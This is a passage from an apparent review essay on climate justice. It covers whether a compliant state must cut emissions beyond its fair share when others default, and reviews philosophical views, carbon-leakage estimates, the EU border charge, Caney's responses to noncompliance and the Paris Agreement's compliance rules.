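The number of boats Italy has already saved makes no difference to the people on a boat that is sinking now. A long crisis is a very good reason for the other members to take over some of the work, but a poor reason for Italy to let people drown if it could still reach them without an unreasonable burden. The same seems true of emissions, because next year's tonnes will do as much lasting damage as this year's. A longer crisis therefore mainly strengthens B's claim on A, and it reduces what B owes the victims only when the accumulated burden brings B to its limit.

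The better reply to Murphy is therefore that his principle already gives the wrong answer in the pond case, and that calling a problem a standing one does not fix the principle.

Schwenkenbecher's other reply is that Murphy's principle is about beneficence, whereas emission cuts fall under the stricter duty not to harm. This clearly explains why B must make its first 30 units of cuts, but less clearly why it must make the other 25. If Miller is right that a compliant state's remaining emissions are innocent, B's extra cuts prevent harm that A is doing, so they seem to be a matter of beneficence after all.

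But emitting within a fair share may become wrong when others emit too much. Suppose a bridge can carry ten tonnes and two lorry drivers each have the right to take five tonnes across. One drives on with eight. The other must now wait, although she is within her share and not at fault, because driving on would bring down the bridge. The first driver's excess has made the second driver's duty not to harm more demanding.

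Climate change partly resembles the bridge case. A's excess uses up the atmosphere's limited capacity, and B's later emissions add to the damage. Miller's exception for tipping points allows for something like the bridge's collapse. Since the risk of tipping points grows gradually with warming, it is hard to see why the exception should apply only when a disaster is close. An important difference is that the driver only has to wait, while B cannot stop all its emissions at once without serious hardship. The duty not to harm can therefore support cuts beyond B's fair share, but only up to a reasonable limit.

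### What B owes on each view

The views differ on how much B owes and on whether others may enforce it. In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Stemplowska contrasts the view that the willing have only a humanitarian obligation with what she calls the responsive view, which holds that a duty to take up the slack can be enforceable. Defenders of the responsive view differ on the conditions for enforcement. She and David Owen developed the view for the protection of refugees. The table applies each view to B, whose fair share is 30 units and whose limit is 55.

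| View | What B owes | May others force B beyond 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | 30 units as a matter of justice, and a humanitarian obligation to do more | No |
| Murphy, applied to climate | The sacrifice that 30 units would have cost, used where it achieves most | Not if this requires a greater sacrifice |
| Hohl and Roser | 30 units, and more where the rights at stake outweigh the unfairness | Arguably, because the duty rests on human rights |
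| Schwenkenbecher | Up to 55 units | She calls for voluntary cuts, though she treats the shortfall as an injustice |
| Responsive view, applied to climate | 30 units, and more under further conditions | Yes, under those conditions |

A conscientious government might act the same way whether it accepted Miller's view or Schwenkenbecher's, since both give it moral reasons to cut more than 30 units. The difference matters more to C, which has cut its 20 units and may suffer badly from warming. On Miller's view, C can appeal to B's humanity but cannot demand the extra cuts as a right. That seems too weak if B can prevent serious violations of human rights without taking on an unreasonable burden.

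The case for forcing B to make A's cuts is weaker than the case that B has a duty to make them. States that can put pressure on B should first put it on A, and turn to B only if A is too powerful to move or the pressure on it has failed. If a coalition forced B, the one rich state that had complied, and left A alone, it would also give governments a reason to avoid seeming willing to make cuts.

### What A owes B afterwards

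Schwenkenbecher thinks defaulting states become obliged to restore fairness later and compensate those who did more. They might pay for the extra cuts or take over part of the willing states' adaptation costs. The willing states might also make their later cuts more slowly.

Suppose that in the next period the fair shares are again 50, 30 and 20. To compensate B for its extra 25 units, A would have to cut 75 while B cuts only 5. If B cut only 5 and A cut no more than 50, total cuts would fall 25 units short, and future victims would bear the burden of compensating B. B therefore has to keep cutting its full share until A actually cuts more. A also owes the victims the 25 units that nobody cut in the first period, so it would have to cut 100 units altogether, and even then the cuts would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

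The case is more complicated when several states shirk, because each may be able to say that its own default added nothing to B's burden. Suppose A is two states, each with a share of 25, and neither cuts anything. If one had complied, 25 units would still have been missing and B would still have gone to its limit of 55. Finley discusses a rescue with the same structure. Six children are drowning, and three people could each save two of them, but none can save more than three. Two of the people do nothing, so the third saves three. If one of the other two had helped, the third would still have had to save three.

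Finley answers that each of the two shares responsibility if their failures together imposed the burden and each could have done her part. He imagines a poisoned man who needs an antidote made from two ingredients, each held by a different person. If one refuses and the other is ready to give hers, only the one who refuses is responsible for his death. If both refuse, both are responsible, although neither could have saved him alone. By the same reasoning, each half of A would owe B part of the compensation. A state that missed its target because of a war would owe no compensation if the war had left it no fair opportunity to comply.

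McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, gives another reason to charge developed states for their noncompliance. He argues that noncompliance disrespects people alive today who have close ties to those most vulnerable to climate change. He thinks this disrespect is an injustice in addition to the warming, and that it can justify departing from a division of costs based on ability to pay.

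A has already ignored a larger obligation, so it is doubtful that it will ever compensate B. Schwenkenbecher accepts that compensation may never come. She thinks this affects how much a state can do, but does not release it from the duty to do more within its capacity. B would therefore have to calculate its limit assuming that A will not pay, and if B could afford the 55 units only with A's money, its limit would be below 55 units.

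## 1991 to 2026: whether extra cuts lower emissions or let others emit more

A duty to take up the slack makes sense only if extra cuts reduce the world's emissions. Miller worried that they might not, because a state that sees others compensating has a reason to do even less. Economists add that even if no government responds this way, some of the burning may move elsewhere when one country makes fossil fuels or heavy industry more expensive. Either way, B could cut an extra 25 units and the world's emissions would fall by less than 25.

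### When other governments relax

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts emissions further than its own interest requires, perhaps hoping to set a good example. Brandt (2003) restated the model simply in *Unilateral actions*. Each government cuts emissions until cutting one more unit would cost its country more than the country would gain. The more the world has already cut, the less each further cut is worth. So when one country cuts further, some cuts that were barely worthwhile for the other country no longer are, and its government drops them.

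How many it drops depends on two rates. Let *d* be the amount by which one more unit of cuts, made anywhere, lowers the value of the next unit to that country. Let *r* be the amount by which each unit the country makes itself raises the cost of its next one. For every extra unit the leader cuts, the other country changes its own cut by

−*d* / (*d* + *r*) units.

If *d* is $10 million and *r* is $40 million, the answer is −0.2. When the leader cuts 25 more units, the other country cuts 5 fewer, and total cuts rise by 20. Because *r* is above zero, the other country never offsets the leader's whole increase. The offset grows with the number of countries that respond, and four countries like this one would together offset half.

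Hoel found that a country's unilateral cut at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and can raise them if governments go on to negotiate an agreement. He concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to push its government to act alone.

Much depends on the size of *d*. Warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, so the next tonne would do nearly as much damage after B cuts an extra 25 units as before. A government that weighed the damage would therefore have little reason to cut less. A government that cared only about staying within a fixed temperature limit would see no value in cutting more than the limit requires, but current pledges include no cuts beyond that amount.

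The states in the example also differ from those in Hoel's model, where only the leader looks beyond its country's ordinary costs and benefits. A cuts nothing, so it has no cuts to withdraw, although B's efforts might delay A's first cuts. C cuts its 20 units because it owes them, and it still owes them if B does more.

Trade further complicates how a country responds to emission cuts abroad. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide the response into free-riding, leakage and an income effect. The income effect arises because cuts abroad change what a country earns from trade, and richer people may be willing to pay more for a stable climate. Since these effects can work against each other, a country's best response may even be to cut more itself.

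Governments also answer to voters, who may not reason like the governments in Hoel's model. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for restraining fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. Respondents were much more supportive of economic sanctions and public shaming against polluters, especially those breaking a treaty. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) ran survey experiments in China and the United States and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*.

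These findings give a willing government little reason to assume that its voters will withdraw their support as soon as another state fails to make its cuts. However, answering a survey costs nothing, and voters may become less patient with countries that neglect their cuts when their own fuel bills rise. People may also want their country to keep up its own effort without wanting to pay for other countries' cuts.

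### When emissions move elsewhere

Carbon leakage is how much a cut raises emissions elsewhere, as a percentage of that cut. If B cuts an extra 25 units and leakage is 20 per cent, emissions elsewhere rise by 5 units and global emissions fall by 20. At 40 per cent leakage they fall by 15, and leakage would have to reach 100 per cent to cancel the cut.

Below that level, leakage raises the cost of reducing world emissions. If cutting a unit costs B $10 billion, B pays $12.5 billion for each unit by which world emissions fall when leakage is 20 per cent, and $100 billion when it is 90 per cent. On Pölzler's view, this higher cost strengthens the fairness objection. But leakage also affects B's first 30 units, and losing a fifth of their effect would hardly excuse B from making them.

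Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, describe several ways leakage happens. A carbon price makes B's steel more expensive, so customers buy from mills in A, and B's steel companies may build their next plant there. B's lower demand for coal, oil and gas also lowers world prices, so people elsewhere burn more. Leakage can be negative when clean technology developed under B's policy spreads and lowers emissions abroad.

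In *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, Böhringer and Rosendahl show that the trade and fuel-price effects reinforce each other. They also find that leakage through fuel markets is smaller when producers respond strongly to prices. If producers leave more coal in the ground when its price falls, others have less cheap coal to burn.

In an emissions trading system, a government caps total emissions and firms buy and sell permits under the cap. Increases elsewhere can completely offset an extra cut. Suppose B and its neighbours share a market with a fixed number of permits, and B closes a coal plant early. If the plant's permits stay on the market, a neighbour can use them and total emissions do not change. The closure lowers total emissions only if B also cancels the permits.

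### Estimates of leakage

Chen and colleagues compared 25 studies that used economic models to predict leakage from emissions trading. The estimates ranged from −8.25 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. They were lower when more countries took part, and covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions reduced them by nearly 5 percentage points. One study they cite found that leakage through trade would drop from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the European Union's effort. The lower leakage gives B another reason to get A to take part, besides the 50 units that A owes.

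Research on what happened after governments introduced these systems finds less leakage in goods. Chen and colleagues pooled the results of three studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade, but they did find that investment moved. French and German companies shifted some investment out of the European system, and China's pilot schemes drove investment to regions without such schemes, even though the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama prefecture, however, companies also cut emissions at sites the rules did not cover.

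The trade studies do not by themselves prove the models wrong, because most cover years when the European Union shielded vulnerable industries with free permits. Studies of individual firms and sectors also cannot measure leakage across the whole economy, including the effect of cheaper fuel. Chen and colleagues cite American research that estimated leakage at 42 per cent when power plants switched from coal to gas. The researchers warned that the total might pass 100 per cent once one counts the extra coal exports and gas production that accompanied the switch.

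*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) uses trade data for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 per cent and the average 14 per cent. The average is higher because leakage is heavy in a minority of cases, including small open economies and the production of basic metals. A small willing state with a large steel industry should therefore not rely on the median to estimate its own leakage.

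Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, also found an effect on trade, though a temporary one. After the European Union tightened its carbon policy, its carbon-intensive industries increased their imports from large emerging economies faster than their overall use of inputs.

### The European Union's border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is meant to reduce leakage through imports. Importers pay for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emitted in making the goods, at the price European producers pay for permits. The charge applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen. The Union is phasing it in between 2026 and 2034, while phasing out free permits for the same industries. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

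Olijslagers, Brink and colleagues (2024), in *European Carbon Import Tax Effective Against Leakage*, modelled the Union's emissions trading in 2035. Without protection for industry, trading cut the Union's emissions by about 675 million tonnes and raised emissions elsewhere by 230 million, a leakage rate of 34 per cent. Free permits lowered the rate to 28 per cent and the border charge to 17 per cent. The charge did better partly because production outside the Union causes more emissions on average, so the charge raises import prices by more than free permits save European producers.

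The charge does not prevent leakage through world fuel prices, and it does not help European companies that sell abroad. Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz (2026) warn that as exporters lose their free permits, they may lose customers in countries with weaker climate policies. Fadinger, Gerster and colleagues (2026), in *Verlagerung von CO2-Emissionen durch EU-Klimapolitik?*, add that the charge covers too few sectors to have a large effect on world emissions, and that extending it could reduce them considerably more.

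The European Union's carbon charge on imports may achieve more by leading other governments to adopt carbon prices, since they would then collect money that their exporters would otherwise pay to the Union. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research modelled this in *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), assuming a European carbon price of $100 a tonne. In the model, the Union's policy lowered world emissions by 305 million tonnes a year without the charge and by 399 million with it. When the model allowed other governments to respond, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduced their own carbon prices, and the reduction rose to 691 million tonnes.

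In the model, China joined only at a carbon price below $20. Olijslagers and colleagues point out that governments could also retaliate if they regard the charge as protectionism. If the charge worked, it would change other governments' incentives, which Caney treats as a separate response to noncompliance.

The table applies the estimates to B's extra 25 units. The estimates come from different policies and industries, so they show only roughly how much of an extra cut might remain after others emit more.

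| Estimate | Leakage | Reduction left from B's 25 units |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, mean of modelling studies | 27% | 18 |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues, manufacturing, median | 3% | 24 |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues, manufacturing, average | 14% | 21.5 |
| Olijslagers and colleagues, no protection | 34% | 16.5 |
| Olijslagers and colleagues, border charge | 17% | 21 |
| PIK, no border charge | 40% | 15 |
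| PIK, border charge, no response by other governments | 15% | 21 |

### How an early mover can raise others' efforts

Hoel's pessimistic result depends on other governments learning nothing from the leader's cuts. Brandt shows that the result can reverse if they do learn from them. Suppose nobody knows what deep cuts would cost, but the costs are similar across countries. One government pays to find out and learns that they are low. It can't prove this with documents, but it can make a cut so large that a government facing high costs would never choose it. Other governments infer that cuts would be cheap for them too, so they cut more.

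The argument depends on the countries being alike. If B's cuts are cheap because B has unusually good sites for hydropower, A learns only that B will probably cut a lot anyway, and A may do less. Brandt also expects the government that moves first to be disappointed, because it is likely to be the one with the highest hopes of how others will respond, and so the most likely to have overestimated their response.

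Cheaper technology helps even if other governments draw no conclusions from B's conduct. In Hoel's terms, it lowers their cost of cutting emissions, so they cut more even if they care only about their own interests. The unit cost of solar energy fell by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019, according to the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation. Germany and other early buyers had subsidised solar panels for years while the panels were still expensive.

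Hemmerlé and colleagues found that carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both imports and the emissions per unit imported, while support for technology tended to make imports cleaner. If B puts part of its extra effort into developing a cheaper way to make clean steel, mills in A may adopt it even if A has no climate policy.

An extra cut can also meet the condition of another state's pledge. Suppose C has promised to cut 10 more units if a rich state goes beyond its fair share. B's extra cut of 25 units then leads to a total of 35. Even with 20 per cent leakage, global emissions fall by 28 units, which is more than B's own extra cut. This would happen more often if governments tied their pledges to what particular states do. Around Copenhagen, most tied them to a general agreement instead.

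### Taking up the slack in other forms

In 2011, Hohl and Roser replied to the objection that extra cuts are ineffective by arguing that nobody had made the empirical case for it. Later research on leakage mostly supports them. Leakage is high in some industries, but on average well over half of an extra cut remains. Hoel's result is harder to judge because it predicts how governments would respond if they cared only about their own countries' costs and benefits, and many governments act for other reasons too.

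Hohl and Roser also argue that if extra emission cuts were ineffective, a state could still take up the slack in other ways. B could pay to replace A's old coal plants, fund research that any country may use, or help C protect its coast. Schwenkenbecher likewise counts helping other states cut their emissions as taking up the slack. She accepts that if no willing country could make a significant difference to emissions, it might be right to spend only on adaptation.

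Some of these alternatives have the same weaknesses as cuts at home. If A was about to replace its coal plants anyway, B's money just saves A the expense. Closing coal plants in A also lowers the world price of coal, just as closing them in B does. Research is less prone to leakage, because other countries' emissions also fall when they copy a cheaper clean process, but a research project may produce nothing useful. A sea wall in C protects people whatever A does, but it doesn't protect them from heatwaves or failed harvests, so B has good reason to prefer cutting emissions as long as higher emissions elsewhere offset less than half of each cut.

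## 2005 to 2016: Caney's account of how to respond to noncompliance

When other states neglect their emission cuts, a willing state could make extra cuts itself, put pressure on those states, make clean energy cheaper for them, or accept more warming. The political philosopher Simon Caney has worked on how to choose between such responses since 2005. He first argued that the rich must make up for what polluters refuse to do, but by 2016 he had concluded that no single response is right for everyone.

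### What the rich owe when polluters refuse to pay

Caney (2005) pointed out in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* that the polluter pays principle cannot assign every cost of climate change to somebody. Some polluters are dead. Others emitted before they could have known about the harm, so he thinks it would be unfair to charge them. Still others could pay but refuse, and only they are noncompliers.

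Caney assigns the burdens that polluters leave unmet to the most advantaged people in the world, who can bear them most easily. They must either cut their own emissions further or help others cope with the warming. He also gives them a duty to build institutions that discourage noncompliance, and his only reason for this duty is that some polluters refuse to do their share.

In the example of the three states, A is one of the advantaged, so on this view it ought to help make up for polluters who refuse to do their share, including itself. It will presumably ignore that duty too. Caney says in a footnote that when some of the advantaged refuse to help, the others should take over part of their work, up to a limit that depends on the others' means and how much they would have to sacrifice. B therefore owes more than 30 units.

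Caney agrees that this treats B badly. But if B does not make the extra cuts, either poor people must make them or the harm goes ahead, and he finds both worse. B has a just complaint against A, but Caney thinks B should not respond by disregarding the people the warming would harm.

Five years later, in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) again assigned the rich the costs that the polluter pays principle leaves over, but he listed different costs: those from the emissions of earlier generations, from any warming that humans did not cause, and from emissions that poor people need for a decent life. The list no longer includes costs caused by polluters who refuse to pay. Caney holds that these polluters should still bear those costs, but he does not say who should bear them if the polluters refuse. The article is therefore not a direct defence of taking up the slack.

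One of its arguments does extend that far. A rich person may ask why she should pay for something that is not her fault. Caney answers that it is not the fault of the poor or of future victims either, and that one of the three groups will bear the burden whatever happens. The same is true of A's missing 50 units.

In 2010 Caney also asked more of people whose wealth came about unjustly, even if they did nothing wrong themselves, because they cannot defend it as fairly acquired. If B shared the extra work with an equally rich willing state, and only B's wealth came partly from the slave trade, B would have to do more.

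In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, Knight objects that this view leaves the world's poor with very limited duties. Caney does expect poor people to avoid fossil fuels if they can develop without them and without great sacrifice. He also assigns duties to individuals, firms and cities as well as to states, so millionaires in C still have duties even though C is poor.

### From sharing burdens to preventing harm

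In *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*, Caney (2014) distinguishes two ways to think about who must act on climate change. One is to start with the burden of acting and ask how to divide it fairly. The other is to start with the people at risk, ask what would prevent the harm to them, and work back to who must do what. Even a fair division may do little for the victims if half the parties ignore it. Caney therefore argues that those with power over others have a duty to use it to make them comply.

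This moves part of the duty from the wealthy to the powerful, who may not be the same people. Suppose C is poor but mines most of the cobalt that A's car industry needs. In 2005 Caney gave the most advantaged the duty to discourage noncompliance, so C would be exempt. If the duty follows power, C may have to join B in pressing A, although its poverty is a strong reason not to ask it to risk much income.

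The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a duty not to obstruct other people's efforts. It cites research on fossil fuel companies, electric utilities and some labour organisations that worked hard to undermine climate policy. This duty is easier to justify than a duty to make extra cuts, since companies would only have to stop obstructing.

Preventing harm and sharing burdens fairly can still conflict. If B pays A to close A's coal plants, B prevents harm but rewards the state that did nothing. In *Distributive Justice and Climate Change* (2018), Caney asks how much protection potential victims should have, and then separately asks how to divide the burdens of providing it.

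### Why somebody has to bear the shortfall

In *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, Caney (2016) brings the two questions together by describing what a just scheme would achieve. It would give potential victims the protection they are entitled to, require no more total effort than this protection takes, and divide that effort fairly.

The scheme contains no spare effort, so if anyone leaves part of it undone, either the victims get less protection than they should or others have to do more than their fair share.

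Caney lists six possible responses to noncompliance and develops them further in *Climate Change and Non-Ideal Theory* (2016). The least familiar allows victims to act against shirkers. Brandstedt illustrates it with a farmer in a developing country who takes possession of low-carbon technology, an act that would ordinarily be wrong.

| Response | Climate example | Who or what bears the shortfall |
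|---|---|---|
| A weaker target | Governments give up on 1.5°C and accept 2°C | People harmed by the extra warming |
| Reallocated responsibility | B makes some of A's cuts | The willing |
| Burdens shifted to third parties | A hydroelectric dam displaces an indigenous people | Bystanders |
| Burdens that victims impose on shirkers | A poor farmer takes clean technology without permission | Shirkers |
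| Compromised moral ideals | A dam floods a place of great natural value | Things that matter apart from justice |
| Changed incentives | Governments subsidise clean energy, so that firms and consumers switch to it | Shirkers, if they then comply |

Governments have often shifted burdens to third parties without calling this a response to noncompliance. Caney cites biofuels, which governments promoted as a replacement for fossil fuels. Critics blamed American corn ethanol for rising food prices and linked palm oil production in Malaysia to land grabs. Payments to households that sell solar power to the grid can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because wealthier people can afford the panels and poorer customers help pay for them through their bills.

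B would do the same thing if it made its 25 extra units of cuts by taxing fuel until its poorest citizens could not heat their homes, because it would be passing the burden to people who owe nothing more. The burden may also fall on future people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Broome's proposal that people today should cut emissions but pass the cost to later generations. Broome considers this unjust, but would accept it if governments will not agree to an effective treaty on any other terms.

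Caney believes that the six responses cover all the options, though some policies fit more than one. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might disrupt the Indian monsoon and so burden third parties, but the encyclopedia lists such extreme measures as a separate response. A state that withholds its own cuts as a sanction is trying to change incentives, but accepts weaker protection for the victims in the meantime. The list is most useful as a reminder that every response burdens someone, including those that look like doing nothing.

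### How to choose

Caney thinks we need a general theory of justice to choose between the responses, one that covers poverty, health and trade as well as the climate. He calls this approach integrationism. For example, a weaker target threatens people's food supply through drought, and biofuels threaten it by raising prices. If we considered only the climate, we would count the harm from drought but overlook the harm from higher prices.

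His own theory is egalitarian and applies to the whole world. It measures people's shares by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as living in good health or having some control over their surroundings.

Some philosophers prefer to treat climate justice separately from other questions of justice. They argue that people disagree so deeply about justice in general that bringing all of it into climate negotiations would produce deadlock. McLaughlin (2024), in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, also argues against integrationism, the view that these questions should be treated together. The risk of deadlock is a good reason for diplomats to keep their agenda short, but a government deciding whether to build a dam still has to compare the emissions the dam would prevent with the homes it would flood. Caney points out that even someone with separate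 principles for climate and development needs a way to decide when those principles conflict.

### Why B and C owe different things

Caney argues that what someone should do about noncompliance depends partly on how much they have compared with their fair share. He imagines one agent with more than its fair share of goods, one with slightly less and one with far less. Other things being equal, the richest should take the lead, the next should follow, and it may be unfair to ask anything of the poorest.

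A person's responsibility also depends on what they can change. If two people can both influence whether a university sells its shares in fossil fuel companies, the one with more influence has the greater responsibility to try. Timing matters too. When a power plant reaches the end of its life or a country's housing needs renewal, a government can make changes that will be much harder a few years later. Caney does allow that everyone may have a duty to signal to others that they are willing to cooperate, an idea he takes from Holly Lawford-Smith.

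On an egalitarian theory, B has more than it is entitled to, so it should do more about A's missing 50 units. It can do so without cutting 55 units itself. If A sells much of its steel to B, B may be able to do more through trade. If A hardly trades with B but would copy its technology, B should spend more on research. C owes nothing beyond its 20 units if its people have far less than their due. It might also be allowed to use A's patented clean technology without paying for a licence, as the farmer in Brandstedt's example does.

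Caney applies these standards to individuals too, so he would not treat everyone in B alike. A rich family there should contribute much more than a poor one, and the rich of C should contribute too. Speaking of what B and C owe therefore simplifies his view, but this is useful when governments are negotiating.

### Clean energy first

Caney asks what would overcome noncompliance and then who could help to bring it about, rather than trying to list what every agent in the world should do, which nobody could do. His first priority is to develop clean energy and share it with poorer countries. The world can emit only a little more, billions of people need more energy to escape poverty, and many states have failed to cut their emissions. Cheap clean energy would help with all three problems.

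It would also change what a selfish state has reason to do. Suppose cutting a unit of emissions would cost A $10 billion and bring it benefits worth $4 billion from cleaner air and reduced warming. A then cuts nothing. If research funded by B lowers the cost to $3 billion, A gains $1 billion from every unit it cuts, whatever it thinks about justice.

Caney's example of such a policy is Thomas Pogge's proposed Ecological Impact Fund. Governments would pay into the fund, which would reward companies to the extent that they develop and spread clean technologies. The scheme uses companies' desire for profit and does not require them to care about the climate.

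His second priority is to end fossil fuel subsidies. He cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that governments spent $548 billion on them in 2013, four times what they spent on renewable energy. Only 8 per cent of the money reached the poorest fifth of the population, although governments often defend the subsidies as help for the poor. Left-wing critics of fossil fuels and free-market critics of subsidies could campaign together against the subsidies.

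Caney's remaining priorities concern public support. Politicians, scientists, journalists and teachers should explain climate change in ways that appeal to people with different political views, so that governments can keep strict policies in place for years. People also need to see what life without fossil fuels would be like, and Caney mentions Transition Towns, local projects that try to show this. His one proposal on international politics is that campaigners use the regular reviews under the Paris Agreement to hold governments to account.

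None of these priorities is for a willing state simply to cut more than its share, although Caney says elsewhere in the article that further cuts may be right for a wealthy American. His emphasis fits the evidence on leakage. But a state that relied on research alone would make the victims bear the risk that the research failed or came too late.

### Whether the account guides action

Brandstedt doubts that theories of this kind have clear practical implications. Caney tells an agent to list the options, judge them by a theory of justice and consider what is feasible. A government could follow these steps and still not know what to do.

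Caney's account rules out some policies. B may not make up for A's default by displacing villagers in C, at least while B can afford to make the cuts in other ways. B also may not accept a weaker target merely to save money, and it may not expect C to make up the shortfall because C's cuts would be cheaper, unless B pays for them.

The account is less decisive when B has several good options. Suppose B can cut an extra 25 units at home or put trade pressure on A, but not both, and the pressure has an even chance of making A cut its full 50. Either measure would produce 25 units of cuts on average. If the pressure works, the victims are fully protected and B does no more than its share, but if it fails, the victims bear the harm from all 50 missing units. We can tell from Caney's description of a just scheme what is at stake in this choice, but not how much risk to the victims B may take for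 a fairer result.

His theory of justice helps more. The people who would suffer most if the pressure failed are mostly poorer than the people of B, so an egalitarian would have good reason to prefer the certain 25 units. Someone could still disagree if they thought the chance of fuller compliance in later years was worth the risk.

Brandstedt also worries that asking compliant states to do more may make them stop complying. If B's voters resented making A's cuts, they might elect a government that made no cuts at all. If the chance of this were above about 45 per cent, B would cut less on average by aiming for 55 units than by staying at 30.

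This is a serious practical problem, and Caney's method can take account of it, because what is feasible depends partly on what B can sustain. But B's government should not be too quick to use it as an excuse, because it has some influence over whether its voters accept the extra cuts, for example through how it divides the cost between rich and poor.

### How much depends on equality

Caney invites readers who reject his theory of justice to use their own. Many would reach similar conclusions about B and C. Sufficientarians, who think justice requires that everyone have enough, would ask people above that level to do more and would normally exempt the poorest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they might make an exception if very large numbers of future people could have enough only with the help of the poor.

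The theories disagree about states in the middle, such as a fourth state whose people all live decently but have half as much as the people of B. A sufficientarian could ask this state to make extra cuts alongside B, but an egalitarian would say that it still has less than its due, so B should do more first.

Other theories would change the answer for B. If a state is entitled to whatever wealth it acquired fairly, B may have no more than its due even though it is rich. It might still owe help to the victims of warming, but its greater wealth would not be a reason to start with B. On Miller's view, B's extra cuts would remain a humanitarian matter that nobody could enforce.

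Caney's theory implies a reply to B's complaint, though he does not make it in these articles. B complains that making A's cuts is unfair because B has already done its fair share of the climate work. An integrationist considers everything B has. If B would still have more than its just share of the world's goods after cutting 55 units, the extra work would take nothing B was entitled to keep. B can still complain that A, which is just as privileged, has done none of the work, but that complaint gives B no claim against the victims. Caney's egalitarian premises therefore make it much easier to show that B must do more. Someone who rejects them has to argue that the victims' rights are weighty enough to require it.

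### Posner's objection

The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice* that a climate treaty is feasible only if it leaves every state better off, by its own standards, than it would be without a treaty. In *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, Posner says that if negotiators insist on a fair treaty, for instance one that charges past polluters or redistributes wealth to the poor, there will be no treaty.

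According to Posner, Caney argues that governments refuse fair treaties because they fear their voters, and that voters have a duty not to punish a government for doing what justice requires and should press it to do so. Posner replies that voters do not recognise this duty, so it changes nothing. He thinks they will at best tolerate a treaty that prevents more harm than it costs them.

Caney asks what governments and voters have a duty to do, while Posner asks what treaties governments would accept. Voters who would punish a government for signing a fair treaty could choose otherwise, so their unwillingness does not cancel their duty. If it did, hardly anyone would count as a noncomplier, because any government that refused to act could cite its refusal as proof that action was not feasible. But a duty that nobody accepts is of little use to someone drafting a treaty, who needs to know what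 governments will sign.

Caney's 2016 work offers a better reply to Posner, because Caney treats what voters will accept as changeable. Cheaper clean energy lowers the cost of a fair treaty, and better communication may make voters willing to pay more. Neither will happen quickly, so Posner may still be right about the next treaty even if he is wrong about later ones.

Posner's condition can also produce very unfair results. Suppose B and C will make their own cuts in any case, and the treaty has to get A to cut its 50 units at $10 billion each. Each unit cut is worth $4 billion to A, $5 billion to B and $3 billion to C. The cuts would cost A $500 billion and bring it only $200 billion in benefits, so it will not sign unless the others pay it more than $300 billion. B gains $250 billion from A's cuts and, under the condition, will pay less than that, so C has to pay A more than $50 billion.

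All three states are better off, but a poor state that has done its share pays a rich one to stop shirking. Posner and Weisbach themselves recognise that powerful states may demand so much compensation that others bear more than their fair share of the burden.

A willing state could prevent this. If B alone paid A slightly more than $300 billion, B would be about $50 billion worse off than with no treaty, and C would pay nothing. Posner's condition treats this as infeasible because B would be worse off, but a willing state may pay more than it gains. Whether a real government would pay that much is an open question.

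Even then B should hesitate, because A would be demanding payment for giving up emissions it had no right to, a demand Shue called bullying. If B could get A to cut emissions by making clean energy cheaper or by taxing A's exports, B would protect the same victims without paying A for having refused to cut.

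## Since 2015: how the Paris Agreement treats pledges that fall short

In December 2015, governments agreed on the climate treaty they had failed to reach at Copenhagen. They did so by letting each state decide how much to cut its emissions. This avoided the dispute over fair shares but left no official way to tell which states are doing their part and which are leaving it to others.

### What each state has to do

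Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain successive nationally determined contributions that it intends to ...". A nationally determined contribution (NDC) is a state's own climate plan, usually with an emission target for a particular year. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, the political philosopher Anna Stilz (2024) points out that states have no binding legal duty to reach these targets. They only have to make a good-faith effort, although courts have begun to read stricter duties into the treaty.

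States submit a new nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years. Article 4.3 sets the expectation that each NDC will go beyond the last one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", given its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances.

The expectation of progress measures a state's new pledge only against its previous one. Suppose A, whose fair share is 50 units in every period, pledges nothing in the first round, 2 units in the second and 4 in the third. Each new pledge is an improvement, but at this rate A will need 125 years to reach its fair share. B pledged its full fair share of 30 units in the first round, so it falls short of the expectation unless it pledges more than 30 in the second. A's pledges are not the highest it could make, but A itself is the first to judge what is possible for it.

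Article 14 provides for a global stocktake, a review of the parties' "collective progress" every five years. Its results are supposed to inform the next NDCs, but each government decides what to do with them. The first stocktake was in 2023 and the next is due in 2028. According to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, the date of the next IPCC report is uncertain, so governments may have to do without the latest science.

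Article 15 sets up a committee of experts to promote compliance in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Under rules that the parties adopted in 2018, the committee can open a case when a state fails to submit an NDC or a required report, but it may not examine what the NDC contains. If A submits a pledge of zero on time, the committee cannot open a case. If C has too few officials to finish its NDC, the committee can open a case, but it can only talk to the government, help it find support, recommend a plan of action and state publicly that the NDC is missing.

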